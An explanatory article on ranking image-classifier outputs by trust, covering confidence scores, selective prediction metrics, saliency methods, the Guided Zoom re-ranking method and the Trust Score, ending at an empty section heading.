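# Using the evidence behind a prediction to decide which classifier outputs to trust

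## What it means to rank classifier outputs by trust

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species, car models, or the presence or absence of a disease on a chest X-ray. Engineers build one by training a neural network on images that people have labelled. The trained network returns a label and a confidence score for every image it receives. It does this even when the label is wrong, and a user can't tell from the label alone whether it is correct.

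Ranking outputs by trust is a way to deal with a classifier's mistakes without changing the trained network, called the base classifier. Each output gets a trust signal, which is any number, available without the true label, that is meant to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. A user can then act on the outputs near the top of the ranking and send those near the bottom to a person. Confidence is the simplest trust signal to obtain because the classifier has already computed it. Other signals use the evidence, meaning the part of the image (or the features computed from it) that raised the score of a given class. A bird classifier may be 90% confident in "Caspian tern" because of the beak or because of the beach behind the bird, and the hope is that examining the evidence would distinguish the two cases.

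### From features to probabilities

Many of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers of small filters. The last such layer produces a set of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid, often 14 by 14 cells, whose values are high where some visual pattern occurs, for example a striped wing. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. In the design that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied, the network averages each grid over its $Z$ cells and adds up the averages with class-specific weights:

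$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The result $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. Training sets the weight $w^c_k$, which is positive if feature $k$ counts for the class and negative if it counts against it. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Suppose the scores for Caspian tern, elegant tern and herring gull are 4, 3 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the label is "Caspian tern" and the confidence is 0.705.

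These probabilities sum to one whatever the image shows. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that separates apes from bears and then receives a picture of a meerkat or a house number. It has to split all the probability between ape and bear. So predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

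When the first choice is wrong, the correct class is usually close behind, and the score formula suggests why. Similar classes share features. A photograph of an elegant tern raises the score of the Caspian tern too, small details settle the order of the two, and both finish far ahead of any woodpecker. The k classes with the highest probabilities are the top-k classes, and top-k accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among them. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, report these shares for three networks of the same type (ResNet-50) on fine-grained datasets, where the classes differ only in detail:

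| True class is among the | 200 bird species | 196 car models | 120 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 85.86% | 89.73% | 85.84% |
| top 2 | 93.10% | 96.18% | 94.59% |
| top 5 | 97.48% | 98.79% | 98.74% |
| top 10 | 98.64% | 99.38% | 99.49% |

When the network misclassifies a bird, its second choice is correct about half the time, and its top ten choices include the correct class about nine times out of ten. The gap also appears on datasets that aren't fine-grained. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 everyday classes, Zhou and colleagues listed a top-1 error of 31.9% and a top-5 error of 11.3% for GoogLeNet, a strong network of 2015.

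### Rejecting a label and changing a label

A trust signal can serve two purposes. One is to decide whether to accept a label. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) formalises this as selective prediction, in which a system pairs a classifier $f$ with a trust signal $\kappa$ and a threshold $\theta$. The system returns the label $f(x)$ if $\kappa(x) \geq \theta$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

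Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, shows the tradeoff between answering more often and making fewer errors. The base classifier was 93.54% accurate. They used about 5,000 labelled images to find a threshold on the largest class probability that would keep the error rate below 1%. On about 5,000 other images, the system answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. The method guarantees with 99.9% probability that the error rate stays under the target, provided that new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Images from a hospital with different scanners and patients would not meet this condition, a problem known as distribution shift.

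Failure detection is the same problem with the focus on errors. The task is to separate wrong outputs from correct ones without the true labels. Jaeger and colleagues stress that this differs from detecting unusual inputs, though the two are easy to confuse. A classifier can label an unusual image correctly or mislabel an ordinary one.

Abstaining doesn't change any labels, so it can't change accuracy over all inputs. If the CIFAR-10 system has to answer every time, it still errs on about 6.5% of images, however good the trust signal is. Re-ranking is meant to improve that accuracy by changing some labels. A re-ranking method computes an additional signal for each of the top-k classes and reorders them, and the class ranked first becomes the new label.

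Re-ranking can correct wrong labels, but it can also replace correct ones, so its net effect on accuracy is the share of images it corrects minus the share it spoils. Top-k accuracy limits the corrections, because reordering can't add a class that isn't in the list. With k = 10, re-ranking can raise the bird classifier's accuracy by at most 12.8 percentage points, but it could spoil any of the 85.9% of images that are already labeled correctly. To raise accuracy, a re-ranker therefore has to preserve correct labels far more reliably than it corrects wrong ones.

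Rejection compares a signal across images, while re-ranking compares it across the candidate classes of a single image, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A measure of blur could help decide which photographs to reject, but it can't reorder the candidate classes because it is the same for all of them. Another signal might order the classes well within each image but vary so much between images that no single threshold works for rejection. The distinction shrinks only when there are two classes, as with a disease that is either present or absent. Rejecting one answer then points to the other, although flipping the label improves accuracy only where the original is wrong more than half the time.

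### Measuring a trust signal

Suppose a trust signal sorts five of a classifier's outputs from most to least trusted. In that order, the outputs are right, right, wrong, right, and wrong.

The failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher trust signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. For example, if five outputs ranked from highest to lowest signal are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, they form six pairs of one correct and one wrong output. The signal orders every pair correctly except the third and fourth outputs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect signal scores 1, and 0.5 means that the signal is uninformative about correctness. A score below 0.5 means that wrong outputs tend to have higher signals than correct ones.

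The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the outputs kept against the share kept. Adding the five outputs one at a time gives its points:

| Outputs kept | Output just added | Coverage | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The mean of the last column is 0.197. This is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses this form of AURC. The final entry is 2/5 for any trust signal, because full coverage includes every output. Even a perfect ordering of these outputs would give 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, with a mean of 0.13.

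AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier, and researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) treats it as a flaw and relies on AUROC and similar measures instead. An ensemble of several networks is usually more accurate than a single network, so it can have a better AURC even if it is no better at detecting its own errors. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because some methods change the classifier they are supposed to judge, for instance through a different training loss. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. This disagreement mostly goes away when the base classifier is fixed, since every signal is then tested on the same errors. It still matters for re-ranking, which changes the labels and hence the errors.

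*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) also criticizes AURC for giving too much weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. Swapping the first and third outputs in the example, so that the most trusted one is wrong, raises the AURC from 0.197 to 0.497. The paper proposes counting accepted errors as a share of all outputs rather than of accepted outputs. With this measure, the same swap raises the average from 0.16 to 0.24.

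These numbers also depend on the reference labels, which contain errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that a relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found 11.1% of the original labels to be wrong. A further 30% of the images contain several labelled objects, so a classifier may correctly name one object while the original label names another. The share of wrong labels rises to 61% among the images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the paper's comparison appeared to misclassify. An evaluation that uses the original labels may therefore penalise a trust signal for correctly ranking such an output highly.

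Some researchers respond by counting any valid label as correct. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 networks on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a later test set that follows the same protocol. Top-1 accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2, but the drop was between 0 and 11 points when any valid label counted. However, as *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) points out, these more permissive scores cannot be compared with the single-label scores of the past decade.

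### Finding the evidence with saliency maps

To use evidence as a trust signal, one first has to find it. A saliency map is an image-shaped map of how much each region contributed to the score of a class. Class activation mapping, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, obtains one from the score formula above by leaving out the average over positions:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k \, A^k_{ij}$$

Each cell in the map's coarse grid holds the weighted sum of the features found there. Cells with large positive values supplied the evidence for class $c$. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image for display. The average of the map over the grid equals the class score, apart from a constant if the network uses one.

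Every class has a map, including those the classifier did not choose. Zhou and colleagues show a building whose true label is "dome", with maps for the five most probable classes. The map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. Having separate maps is useful for re-ranking, which has to compare the evidence for the first choice with the evidence for the alternatives.

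Class activation mapping works only if the averaging step leads directly to the class scores. Many networks have further layers in between. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and trained the networks again, which in most cases cost one or two points of accuracy. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, avoids the surgery. In place of the learned weights, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, use gradients, which measure how much the class score $y^c$ (taken before softmax) would change if a cell of a feature map changed slightly:

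$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM first runs a forward pass to get the feature maps and the score. It then runs a partial backward pass to get the gradients, and averages them over the grid to give each feature map its weight $\alpha^c_k$. Finally, it adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they tend to belong to other classes in the picture, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. On a network with the layout that Zhou and colleagues require, Grad-CAM yields the positive part of the class activation map, up to a constant factor.

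Perturbation methods need no access to feature maps. They change the image many times and record what happens to the class score.

- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random subsets of them, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which patches remain. The weight of a patch in that model is its importance.
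- SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A region's importance is the average change in the score when that region joins others already present, taken over the possible orders of joining. Exact calculation is out of reach for an image, so programs estimate it.
- RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, each weighted by the class score that the partly hidden image received. Regions whose visibility goes with a high score come out bright.

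Running a classifier repeatedly to explain each prediction is slow. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM typically takes an order of magnitude less computation than methods that classify altered images. Chapagai and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered versions of each X-ray and estimated SHAP from gradients against 50 background X-rays. The computation required limited them to using both methods on at most 500 X-rays per hospital.

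Faithfulness is the degree to which a saliency map shows what the model used to produce a label. A map can look sensible and still be unfaithful. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the label is right. If a bird's head led the model to the wrong label, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the head.

### Four approaches to trust

Researchers judge whether to trust a classifier's output in several main ways. Some check the evidence regions. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) does this for each of the top-k classes and re-ranks the classes by the result. Others compare the whole input with training examples, reasoning that an image should closely resemble training images that share its correct label. Nguyen and colleagues train a second network to make that comparison. A third approach is to score the explanation by reducing a saliency map to one number. For chest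 X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues compute how strongly the map concentrates on the chest rather than on the rest of the picture.

The remaining approach is to rely on confidence alone and ignore the evidence. The largest class probability, a simple measure of confidence, performed best overall in the 2022 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues. It requires no extra computation, so it is the baseline for any check on the evidence. Beating a random ranking is not enough to show that such a check is worth running.

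## Re-examining the image regions behind each likely class

Guided Zoom is a method for correcting a classifier's labels by re-examining the image regions behind them. Bargal and colleagues circulated it in 2018, presented it at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2019 and published a journal version in 2021. For each of the k most likely classes, the method finds the region that most raised that class's score and crops it. A second network, the Evidence CNN (convolutional neural network), then scores each crop. The final label is the class with the highest weighted sum of these scores and the original probability.

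### The case for comparing evidence

A class probability is one number for the whole image, and it can be raised by things other than the object, such as dataset bias and unbalanced training data, which Bargal and colleagues mention. Suppose a training set has five times as many images of Caspian terns as of elegant terns. When a blurry photograph could show either species, a network makes fewer mistakes on average by choosing the Caspian tern, so its probability for that species partly reflects how common the species was in training.

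A closer look at the bird may show which label to choose. The training set contains many pictures that the base classifier labels correctly, and the regions behind those labels show what good evidence for each species looks like. If the region behind "Caspian tern" in the new photograph looks nothing like the usual evidence for that species, while the region behind "elegant tern" looks just like the usual evidence for elegant terns, then "elegant tern" is the better choice, even though its probability is lower. Bargal and colleagues describe this as making sure that the model has "the right reasons" for a prediction, meaning reasons that cohere with those behind similar correct decisions in training.

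One example is a photograph of a yellow-breasted chat. The base classifier gave its highest probability to the yellow-throated vireo. But the image region behind its score for the chat resembled the regions behind correctly labelled chats in the training set, and the Evidence CNN identified the species correctly.

Guided Zoom needs only the image labels, whereas several earlier systems that compared birds part by part needed people to mark the parts in the training images. An engineer could in principle add the method to any trained convolutional network.

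Other researchers had already run salient regions back through a classifier. As Bargal and colleagues describe *Look and Think Twice* (2015), Cao, Liu and colleagues fed highly salient regions back into the network that had produced the saliency map, which gave them more predictions for the same image and improved accuracy. Rosenfeld and Ullman's *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection* (2016) alternates between classifying an image and zooming in on the region that class activation mapping highlights. Guided Zoom adds a comparison with training evidence, so a class gains from a clear view of a region only if the region also looks like those that supported earlier correct predictions of that class.

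### Finding a region for each candidate

The method needs a separate region for each candidate class. Bargal and colleagues find these regions with contrastive excitation backpropagation, a saliency method that some of them had helped develop.

Plain excitation backpropagation starts at the output of the network, with all the probability on one class, and passes that probability down layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to how strongly each of them excited it. In *Beyond the Visual Analysis of Deep Model Saliency*, a 2022 survey of their group's work, Bargal and Zunino set out the rule. Write $\hat a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the layer above. Then

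$$P(a_i) = \sum_j P(a_i \mid a_j)\,P(a_j), \qquad P(a_i \mid a_j) = \begin{cases} Z_j\,\hat a_i\,w_{ij} & \text{if } w_{ij} \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z_j$ is a constant that makes the shares of unit $j$ add up to one. Connections with negative weights receive nothing. The rule assumes that activations are never negative, which holds for most modern convolutional networks because they use ReLU.

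The contrastive version adds a second pass. It flips the sign of every weight in the final classification layer, which turns the unit for "Caspian tern" into a unit for "not Caspian tern", and passes probability down from that unit too. Subtracting the second map from the first removes the regions that support both units.

For example, in a hypothetical photograph, "thick red bill" has activation 2 and weight 0.6 for the Caspian tern, "black cap" has activation 2 and weight 0.4, and "slender orange bill" has activation 1 and weight −0.5. The positive products are 1.2 and 0.8, so the first pass assigns 60% of the probability to the thick bill, 40% to the cap and none to the slender bill. The plain map would therefore peak on the bill. With the signs flipped, only the slender bill has a positive weight, so it gets 100%. Both bill features draw on the same pixels, so subtracting the second pass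 from the first gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the bill and 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for the cap. The contrastive map peaks on the cap because the bill in this photograph is ambiguous.

The example also shows a weakness of this method, which contrasts each class with all the others together, even though the runner-up matters most. A black cap separates a Caspian tern from most of the other 199 species in the dataset, but elegant terns have black caps too, so the cap doesn't help choose between the two terns, which is the kind of choice a re-ranker usually faces.

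Later saliency methods address this directly. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, map what distinguishes a class from one particular similar class. Their example is the blue grosbeak, first on its own and then against another blue bird, the grandala. The classifier's weights for the two have a cosine similarity of 0.42, where 0 would mean that the weights have nothing in common and 1 that they point in the same direction. For class activation maps, the simplest such contrast is the difference between two maps:

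$$M_c(i,j) - M_d(i,j) = \sum_k (w^c_k - w^d_k)\,A^k_{ij}$$

A feature that counts equally for both classes disappears from the map. In the tern example, the cap would disappear, and the map would be strongest where the two species differ. Guided Zoom predates this work, and adding a contrast with the runner-up seems a natural improvement to try.

### Building the reference pool

The reference pool is a collection of image patches, each with a class label, that stands for good evidence. Bargal and colleagues build it from the training images as follows:

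1. Run the base classifier on a training image. If the label is wrong, skip the image.
2. Compute the saliency map for the true class, cut a patch of 150 by 150 pixels around its peak, and add the patch to the pool with the image's label.
3. Cover the peak with a black square of 85 by 85 pixels and run the base classifier on the altered image.
4. If the label is still correct, compute a new saliency map, cut out a second patch around the new peak and add it to the pool. If the label is now wrong, go on to the next image.
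5. Cover the second peak too, and repeat the test once more for a third patch.

Adversarial erasing covers the strongest evidence to reveal the next strongest. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for a different purpose, helping programs outline whole objects. A saliency map often highlights only part of an object, and repeated erasing recovers more of it.

In Guided Zoom, erasing adds more varied evidence for each class to the pool. The face is usually the strongest evidence for a dog breed. Once a black square hides a chihuahua's face, the next two peaks fall on two other parts of the dog. All of these patches are labeled "chihuahua", so the Evidence CNN has to learn several parts of the dog, not just the face.

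The test in step 4 keeps out patches that didn't support a correct decision. If the base classifier no longer recognises the chihuahua once its face is hidden, the region the saliency map highlights next wasn't enough to identify the breed, so it would be odd to store it as good evidence.

The patches from one image are less independent than the description suggests. The black square covers only about a third of a patch's area, so a new peak just outside the square can be as close as 43 pixels to the old one. Two patches that close together share about 70% of their area, so three high scores may partly reflect the same evidence.

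Once the pool is complete, Bargal and colleagues train the Evidence CNN on it as an ordinary classifier that takes a patch and predicts one of the same classes. "Consistent with the training evidence" therefore means only that a network trained on the pool gives the class a high probability. The method doesn't look up the most similar patches in the pool. Like the base classifier, the Evidence CNN must divide all its probability among the known classes, even for a patch that resembles nothing in the pool.

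### Re-ranking the candidates

At test time the method treats each of the top-k classes as if it were the answer. It computes the saliency map for that class, cuts out the patch at the peak, erases the peak, and repeats until it has three patches. The Evidence CNN scores each patch, and only its probability for the class under consideration counts. With $P_c$ for the base classifier's probability of class $c$ and $q_{c,l}$ for the Evidence CNN's probability of class $c$ on the patch cut out after $l$ erasures, the total is

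$$T_c = 0.4\,P_c + 0.3\,q_{c,0} + 0.2\,q_{c,1} + 0.1\,q_{c,2}$$

The class with the largest total becomes the label. Suppose the two leading candidates have these values:

| | Base probability | First patch | Second patch | Third patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Class A | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Class B | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The base classifier chose A, but Guided Zoom changes the label to B. The first-patch score of 0.3 is the probability of A on the patch that best supports A, and 0.8 is the probability of B on the patch that best supports B. The two scores add up to more than one because they usually come from different patches.

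The evidence has a weight of 0.6 and the base probability a weight of 0.4, so the evidence can change the prediction even when the base classifier is confident. In the table, the patches add 0.15 to A's total and 0.44 to B's, a difference of 0.29. For the prediction to remain A, its base probability would have to exceed B's by more than 0.725 (0.29 / 0.4). If the base probabilities were 0.80 for A and 0.15 for B, the totals would be 0.47 and 0.50, and the prediction would still be B.

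The largest class probability is itself a strong sign of whether a prediction can be trusted, so overruling a choice made at 0.80 makes sense only if the Evidence CNN is right more often than the base classifier when they disagree this sharply. Accuracy on the whole test set can't show this, because gains where the top probabilities are close could hide losses where the base classifier is confident.

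The Evidence CNN's patches are also harder to classify at test time than in training. Every patch in the training pool comes from the saliency map of an image's true class. At test time, the method cuts out the strongest evidence for each of five candidate classes, at least four of which are wrong. From a photograph of an elegant tern, for example, it cuts out the region that most strongly supports "Caspian tern" in the base classifier. The Evidence CNN has to give that region a low score for "Caspian tern" without having been trained on such misleading regions. If the base classifier made its mistake because the bill really looks like a Caspian tern's, the Evidence CNN may repeat the mistake when given a close-up of the bill.

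The erasing step creates a smaller mismatch. During training, a second or third patch enters the pool only if the base classifier still labels the image correctly. This can't be checked on a new image, whose true label is unknown, so the later patches may show regions that would not have qualified for the pool. Those patches have lower weights, which limits the effect of the mismatch.

With five candidates and three patches each, the method needs 15 saliency maps and 26 forward passes to produce one label. The base classifier runs once on the original image and 10 times on images with parts erased, and the Evidence CNN runs once on each of the 15 patches.

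### Results on birds, dogs and aircraft

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2019), in *Are CNN Predictions based on Reasonable Evidence?*, a short workshop paper, tested the method on two fine-grained datasets. The conference paper of the same year covered three. The base classifiers were ResNet-101, a general-purpose network, and MA-CNN, a network for fine-grained images that already divides its attention among several parts of the object. The figures are top-1 accuracy:

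| Dataset | Base classifier | Alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | ResNet-101 | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Dogs (Stanford Dogs) | ResNet-101 | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft) | ResNet-101 | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | MA-CNN | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft) | MA-CNN | 89.9% | 90.7% |

Accuracy rose in all five cases, and Bargal and colleagues reported the best results at the time on all three datasets among methods that use only image labels. On aircraft, the ResNet-101 with Guided Zoom also beat two methods that used part annotations (86.6% and 88.4%).

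Most of the benefit came from the first three candidates. With k = 3 the bird classifier reached 85.0%, and raising k to 5 added 0.4 points. The fourth and fifth candidates added 0.1 points for dogs and nothing for aircraft.

The gains are modest next to what re-ranking could achieve. The correct breed was among the top five classes for 98.9% of the dog photographs, so a perfect re-ranker would have gained 12 points. Guided Zoom gained 1.6 points, about an eighth of that.

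Bargal and colleagues also compared Guided Zoom with RA-CNN, a network that zooms repeatedly into a single location. RA-CNN scored 87.3% on dogs and 88.2% on aircraft, both below Guided Zoom, and they concluded that zooming into several places works better than zooming into one. But they compared complete systems, and Guided Zoom's base classifier, ResNet-101, was already within a point of RA-CNN on both datasets by itself. A small difference in the underlying networks could therefore matter as much as the way of zooming. Testing both kinds of zoom on the same base classifier would be more informative.

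The journal version extended the work in two directions. It added a fourth dataset, Stanford Cars, and Bargal and Zunino report that accuracy improved there as well. It also explored several saliency methods. Bargal and colleagues wanted to know whether different methods pick out complementary evidence, which would offer another way of filling the pool. In the variant they call Ensemble Guided Zoom, they skip the erasing and take one patch per image from each of three methods:

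$$\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{P}_{\text{cEB}} \cup \mathcal{P}_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \cup \mathcal{P}_{\text{RISE}}$$

Here cEB is contrastive excitation backpropagation, and Grad-CAM and RISE are the gradient and random-mask methods from the previous section. If the three maps peak on different parts of a bird, their combined patches describe the bird about as fully as repeated erasing does, but if they all peak on the head, the pool contains three nearly identical patches. The public code from Bargal and colleagues supports all three methods. The 2022 survey doesn't rank them, so it doesn't show whether the success of Guided Zoom depends on the kind of saliency map.

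These accuracies are now dated. The ResNet-50 that Nguyen and colleagues used for birds in 2023 was slightly more accurate on its own than the larger ResNet-101 with Guided Zoom, although their network for dogs was still less accurate than Guided Zoom. Better training of the base classifier can evidently improve accuracy as much as this kind of re-ranking. However, Anderson (2024) reports in *Elusive Images Beyond Coarse Analysis for Fine Grained Recognition* that each of the standard fine-grained test sets still contains a sizeable portion of images that no current leading model classifies correctly.

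Such shared errors limit how much any second network can help. An Evidence CNN learns from the same photographs and labels as the base classifier, so it is likely to fail on many of the same images. If fine-grained datasets resemble ImageNet, some of these apparent errors may be correct predictions on mislabeled images. Guo found that wrong labels in ImageNet were most common among the images that every network appeared to misclassify.

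*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) uses a similar comparison to explain mistakes. It measures how similar the regions of a misclassified image are to regions of correctly classified ones, and uses Shapley values (the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP) to isolate the regions that contributed to the error. The method starts from a known misclassification, so as it stands it can't be used to decide whether to trust a prediction.

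### Other explanations for the gain

The complete system is more accurate than its base classifier, but the results don't show that this is for the reason its designers give. The Evidence CNN is an additional network, and combining two networks usually improves accuracy whatever the second one does, because their errors differ.

In the earlier example, a second network could classify the whole image instead of the patches and give A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.6. With the same weights, the totals are 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 for A and 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 for B. The label again changes to B, even though the calculation uses no evidence regions.

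The pool is also a larger training set than the original one, with up to three patches from every image. Creating extra training examples by cropping or altering images, a practice called data augmentation, tends to raise accuracy by itself. *SnapMix*, a paper on augmenting fine-grained data, says that related methods, which crop out discriminative regions to train additional expert networks, implicitly include data augmentation. The same description fits the Evidence CNN.

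A control with randomly placed patches would help distinguish between these explanations. If random patches worked as well as patches from saliency peaks, the saliency maps would be irrelevant. The conference paper reports no such control. Bargal and Zunino report one in the 2022 survey, in a single sentence and without giving numbers. They found that random patches used together with the original images did about as well as the original images alone, and concluded that the gains from Guided Zoom are complementary to those from data augmentation.

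That is evidence against the simplest explanation, that any extra crops would produce the same gain. What else it rules out depends on how the random patches were used, which is unclear from the sentence. If they went through a second network, with the same weighted sum at the end, then adding a network isn't enough to explain the gain either. If they only enlarged the training set of a single network, the second network might still explain it. The mention of data augmentation makes the second reading somewhat more likely.

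Random patches are also an easy opponent. In a photograph of a small bird, many of them will show sky or leaves. *See Better Before Looking Closer*, which proposes cropping guided by attention maps, criticises random cropping for exactly this reason, since it can bring in a lot of background noise. A salient patch could beat a random one merely because it contains the bird. Guided Zoom makes a more specific claim, that the evidence for each class has to match the evidence behind earlier correct decisions about that class. Three further comparisons would test it:

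- A second network that classifies the whole image, with the same 0.6 share of the weight. This would measure the value of a second opinion without any zoom.
- One close-up of the object, identical for every candidate class. If it did as well, the class-specific saliency maps would be unnecessary.
- A pool that includes patches from misclassified training images. If it did as well, the restriction to correct decisions would be unnecessary.

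The last of these may matter little. A network that has learned its training set well labels nearly all of it correctly, so the first filter probably removes few images. The filter applied after each erasure should remove more.

The results with MA-CNN hint that much of the benefit comes from seeing parts of the object in close-up, whether or not they are compared with past evidence. MA-CNN already examines several parts, and Guided Zoom improved it by only 1.2 points on birds and 0.8 on aircraft, against 3.1 and 1.6 for the ResNet-101. The smaller gains could also arise because MA-CNN is more accurate and leaves fewer errors for almost any addition to correct.

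The conference paper doesn't explain the choice of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as weights. The survey explains that the last three decrease because earlier patches are more discriminative, but it gives no reason for the split between the base classifier and the evidence. That split can change the predicted label. When the base classifier gave A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.15, the weighted totals were 0.47 for A and 0.50 for B. Raising the base classifier's weight from 0.4 to 0.8, and shrinking the patch weights to match, changes the totals to 0.69 and 0.27, so the label stays with A. If the designers chose the weights using separate validation images, the reported accuracies are fair estimates. If they compared several sets of weights on the test images and kept the best, the accuracies are somewhat too high, a possibility worth ruling out when the gains are only one or two points.

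### When the training evidence is itself misleading

Guided Zoom would have a more basic problem even if every control favoured it. It treats the evidence behind correct training decisions as good evidence, but a network can reach a correct decision for a bad reason. If most of the Caspian terns in the training set stand on beaches, the base classifier may learn to identify them by the beach. It then labels those photographs correctly, the saliency maps peak on sand, and patches of sand enter the pool under "Caspian tern". When a new photograph shows another tern species on a beach, the sand looks consistent with that pool.

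Adversarial erasing may make this worse. Suppose the first black square covers the bird's head and the second covers its body. If the base classifier still predicts "Caspian tern", the beach is a likely reason, and the rule admits the next patch because the label is still correct. The rule is meant to guarantee that each patch comes from a correct decision, but the patch may not show the bird.

Bargal and colleagues gave dataset bias as one reason to doubt the classifier's first choice. Their check can help when a prediction rests on unusual evidence, such as an odd reflection that raises the wrong species' score. It can't remove a bias that runs through the training set, because the evidence pool comes from the same images. It also can't help if the saliency map is unfaithful and the patch shows something the base classifier didn't use, although such a patch might still improve the label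 by chance if it shows the bird.

A related experiment suggests that good evidence and accuracy are only loosely connected on familiar data. Bargal and Zunino describe a training procedure that pushes a classifier to rely on the labelled object rather than its surroundings, partly by using outlines drawn by people. In tests on two collections of everyday photographs, 25% more of the correctly classified images had a saliency map that peaked on the object, while accuracy on the original kind of image stayed about the same. On six other kinds of image, including clip art, paintings and sketches, the classifier with the better evidence generalised better.

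That procedure changes the base classifier itself, so it isn't a check in the sense used here. But it suggests that relying on the surroundings does little harm when new images resemble the training images, and more when they don't. Guided Zoom's published gains come from the standard test sets for birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. Under distribution shift, the method has to use patches from the old distribution, and a correct label may be based on a region that looks unfamiliar, such as the head of a chihuahua in a pencil drawing. The Evidence CNN could give that region a low score for "chihuahua" and change the label to the wrong breed.

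## Measuring how close an input lies to training examples of its predicted class

Another way to judge a predicted label is to compare the whole input with past cases, regardless of which region the classifier used. This approach treats an output as trustworthy if the model has handled similar cases correctly. In practice, it checks whether the training examples closest to the input have the predicted label.

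Closeness here means the distance between two lists of numbers. The numbers can be the raw input, such as pixel values or the values in a table row, or the activations in one layer of the network. Distance between activations is usually called distance in feature space.

### The Trust Score

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple signal of this kind called the Trust Score, which has a preparation step and a scoring step.

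The preparation step reduces each class to its dense core. For every training example, the program finds the radius of the smallest ball around it that holds k examples of the same class (Jiang and colleagues used k = 10). A large radius means the example is isolated. The program discards the fraction α of examples with the largest radii in each class. Without this step, one elegant tern mislabelled as a Caspian tern could make every similar elegant tern look close to the wrong class.

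The scoring step takes a new input $x$ with predicted class $h(x)$. Write $\hat H_c$ for the core of class $c$ and $d(x, \hat H_c)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest example in it. The Trust Score is

$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq h(x)} d(x, \hat H_c)}{d(x, \hat H_{h(x)})}$$

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "Caspian tern", and the photograph lies 2.0 from the core of that class and 4.0 from the nearest other core. Its score is 4.0 / 2.0 = 2.0. A second photograph with the same label lies 3.0 from the Caspian tern core and 1.5 from the elegant tern core, so its score is 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5. Any score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest remaining training example, would have chosen a different label.

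Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how unusual an input is, a weakness it shares with softmax probabilities. Distances of 400 and 200 also give 2.0, even though an input that far from every class probably belongs to none of them.

### What the theory guarantees

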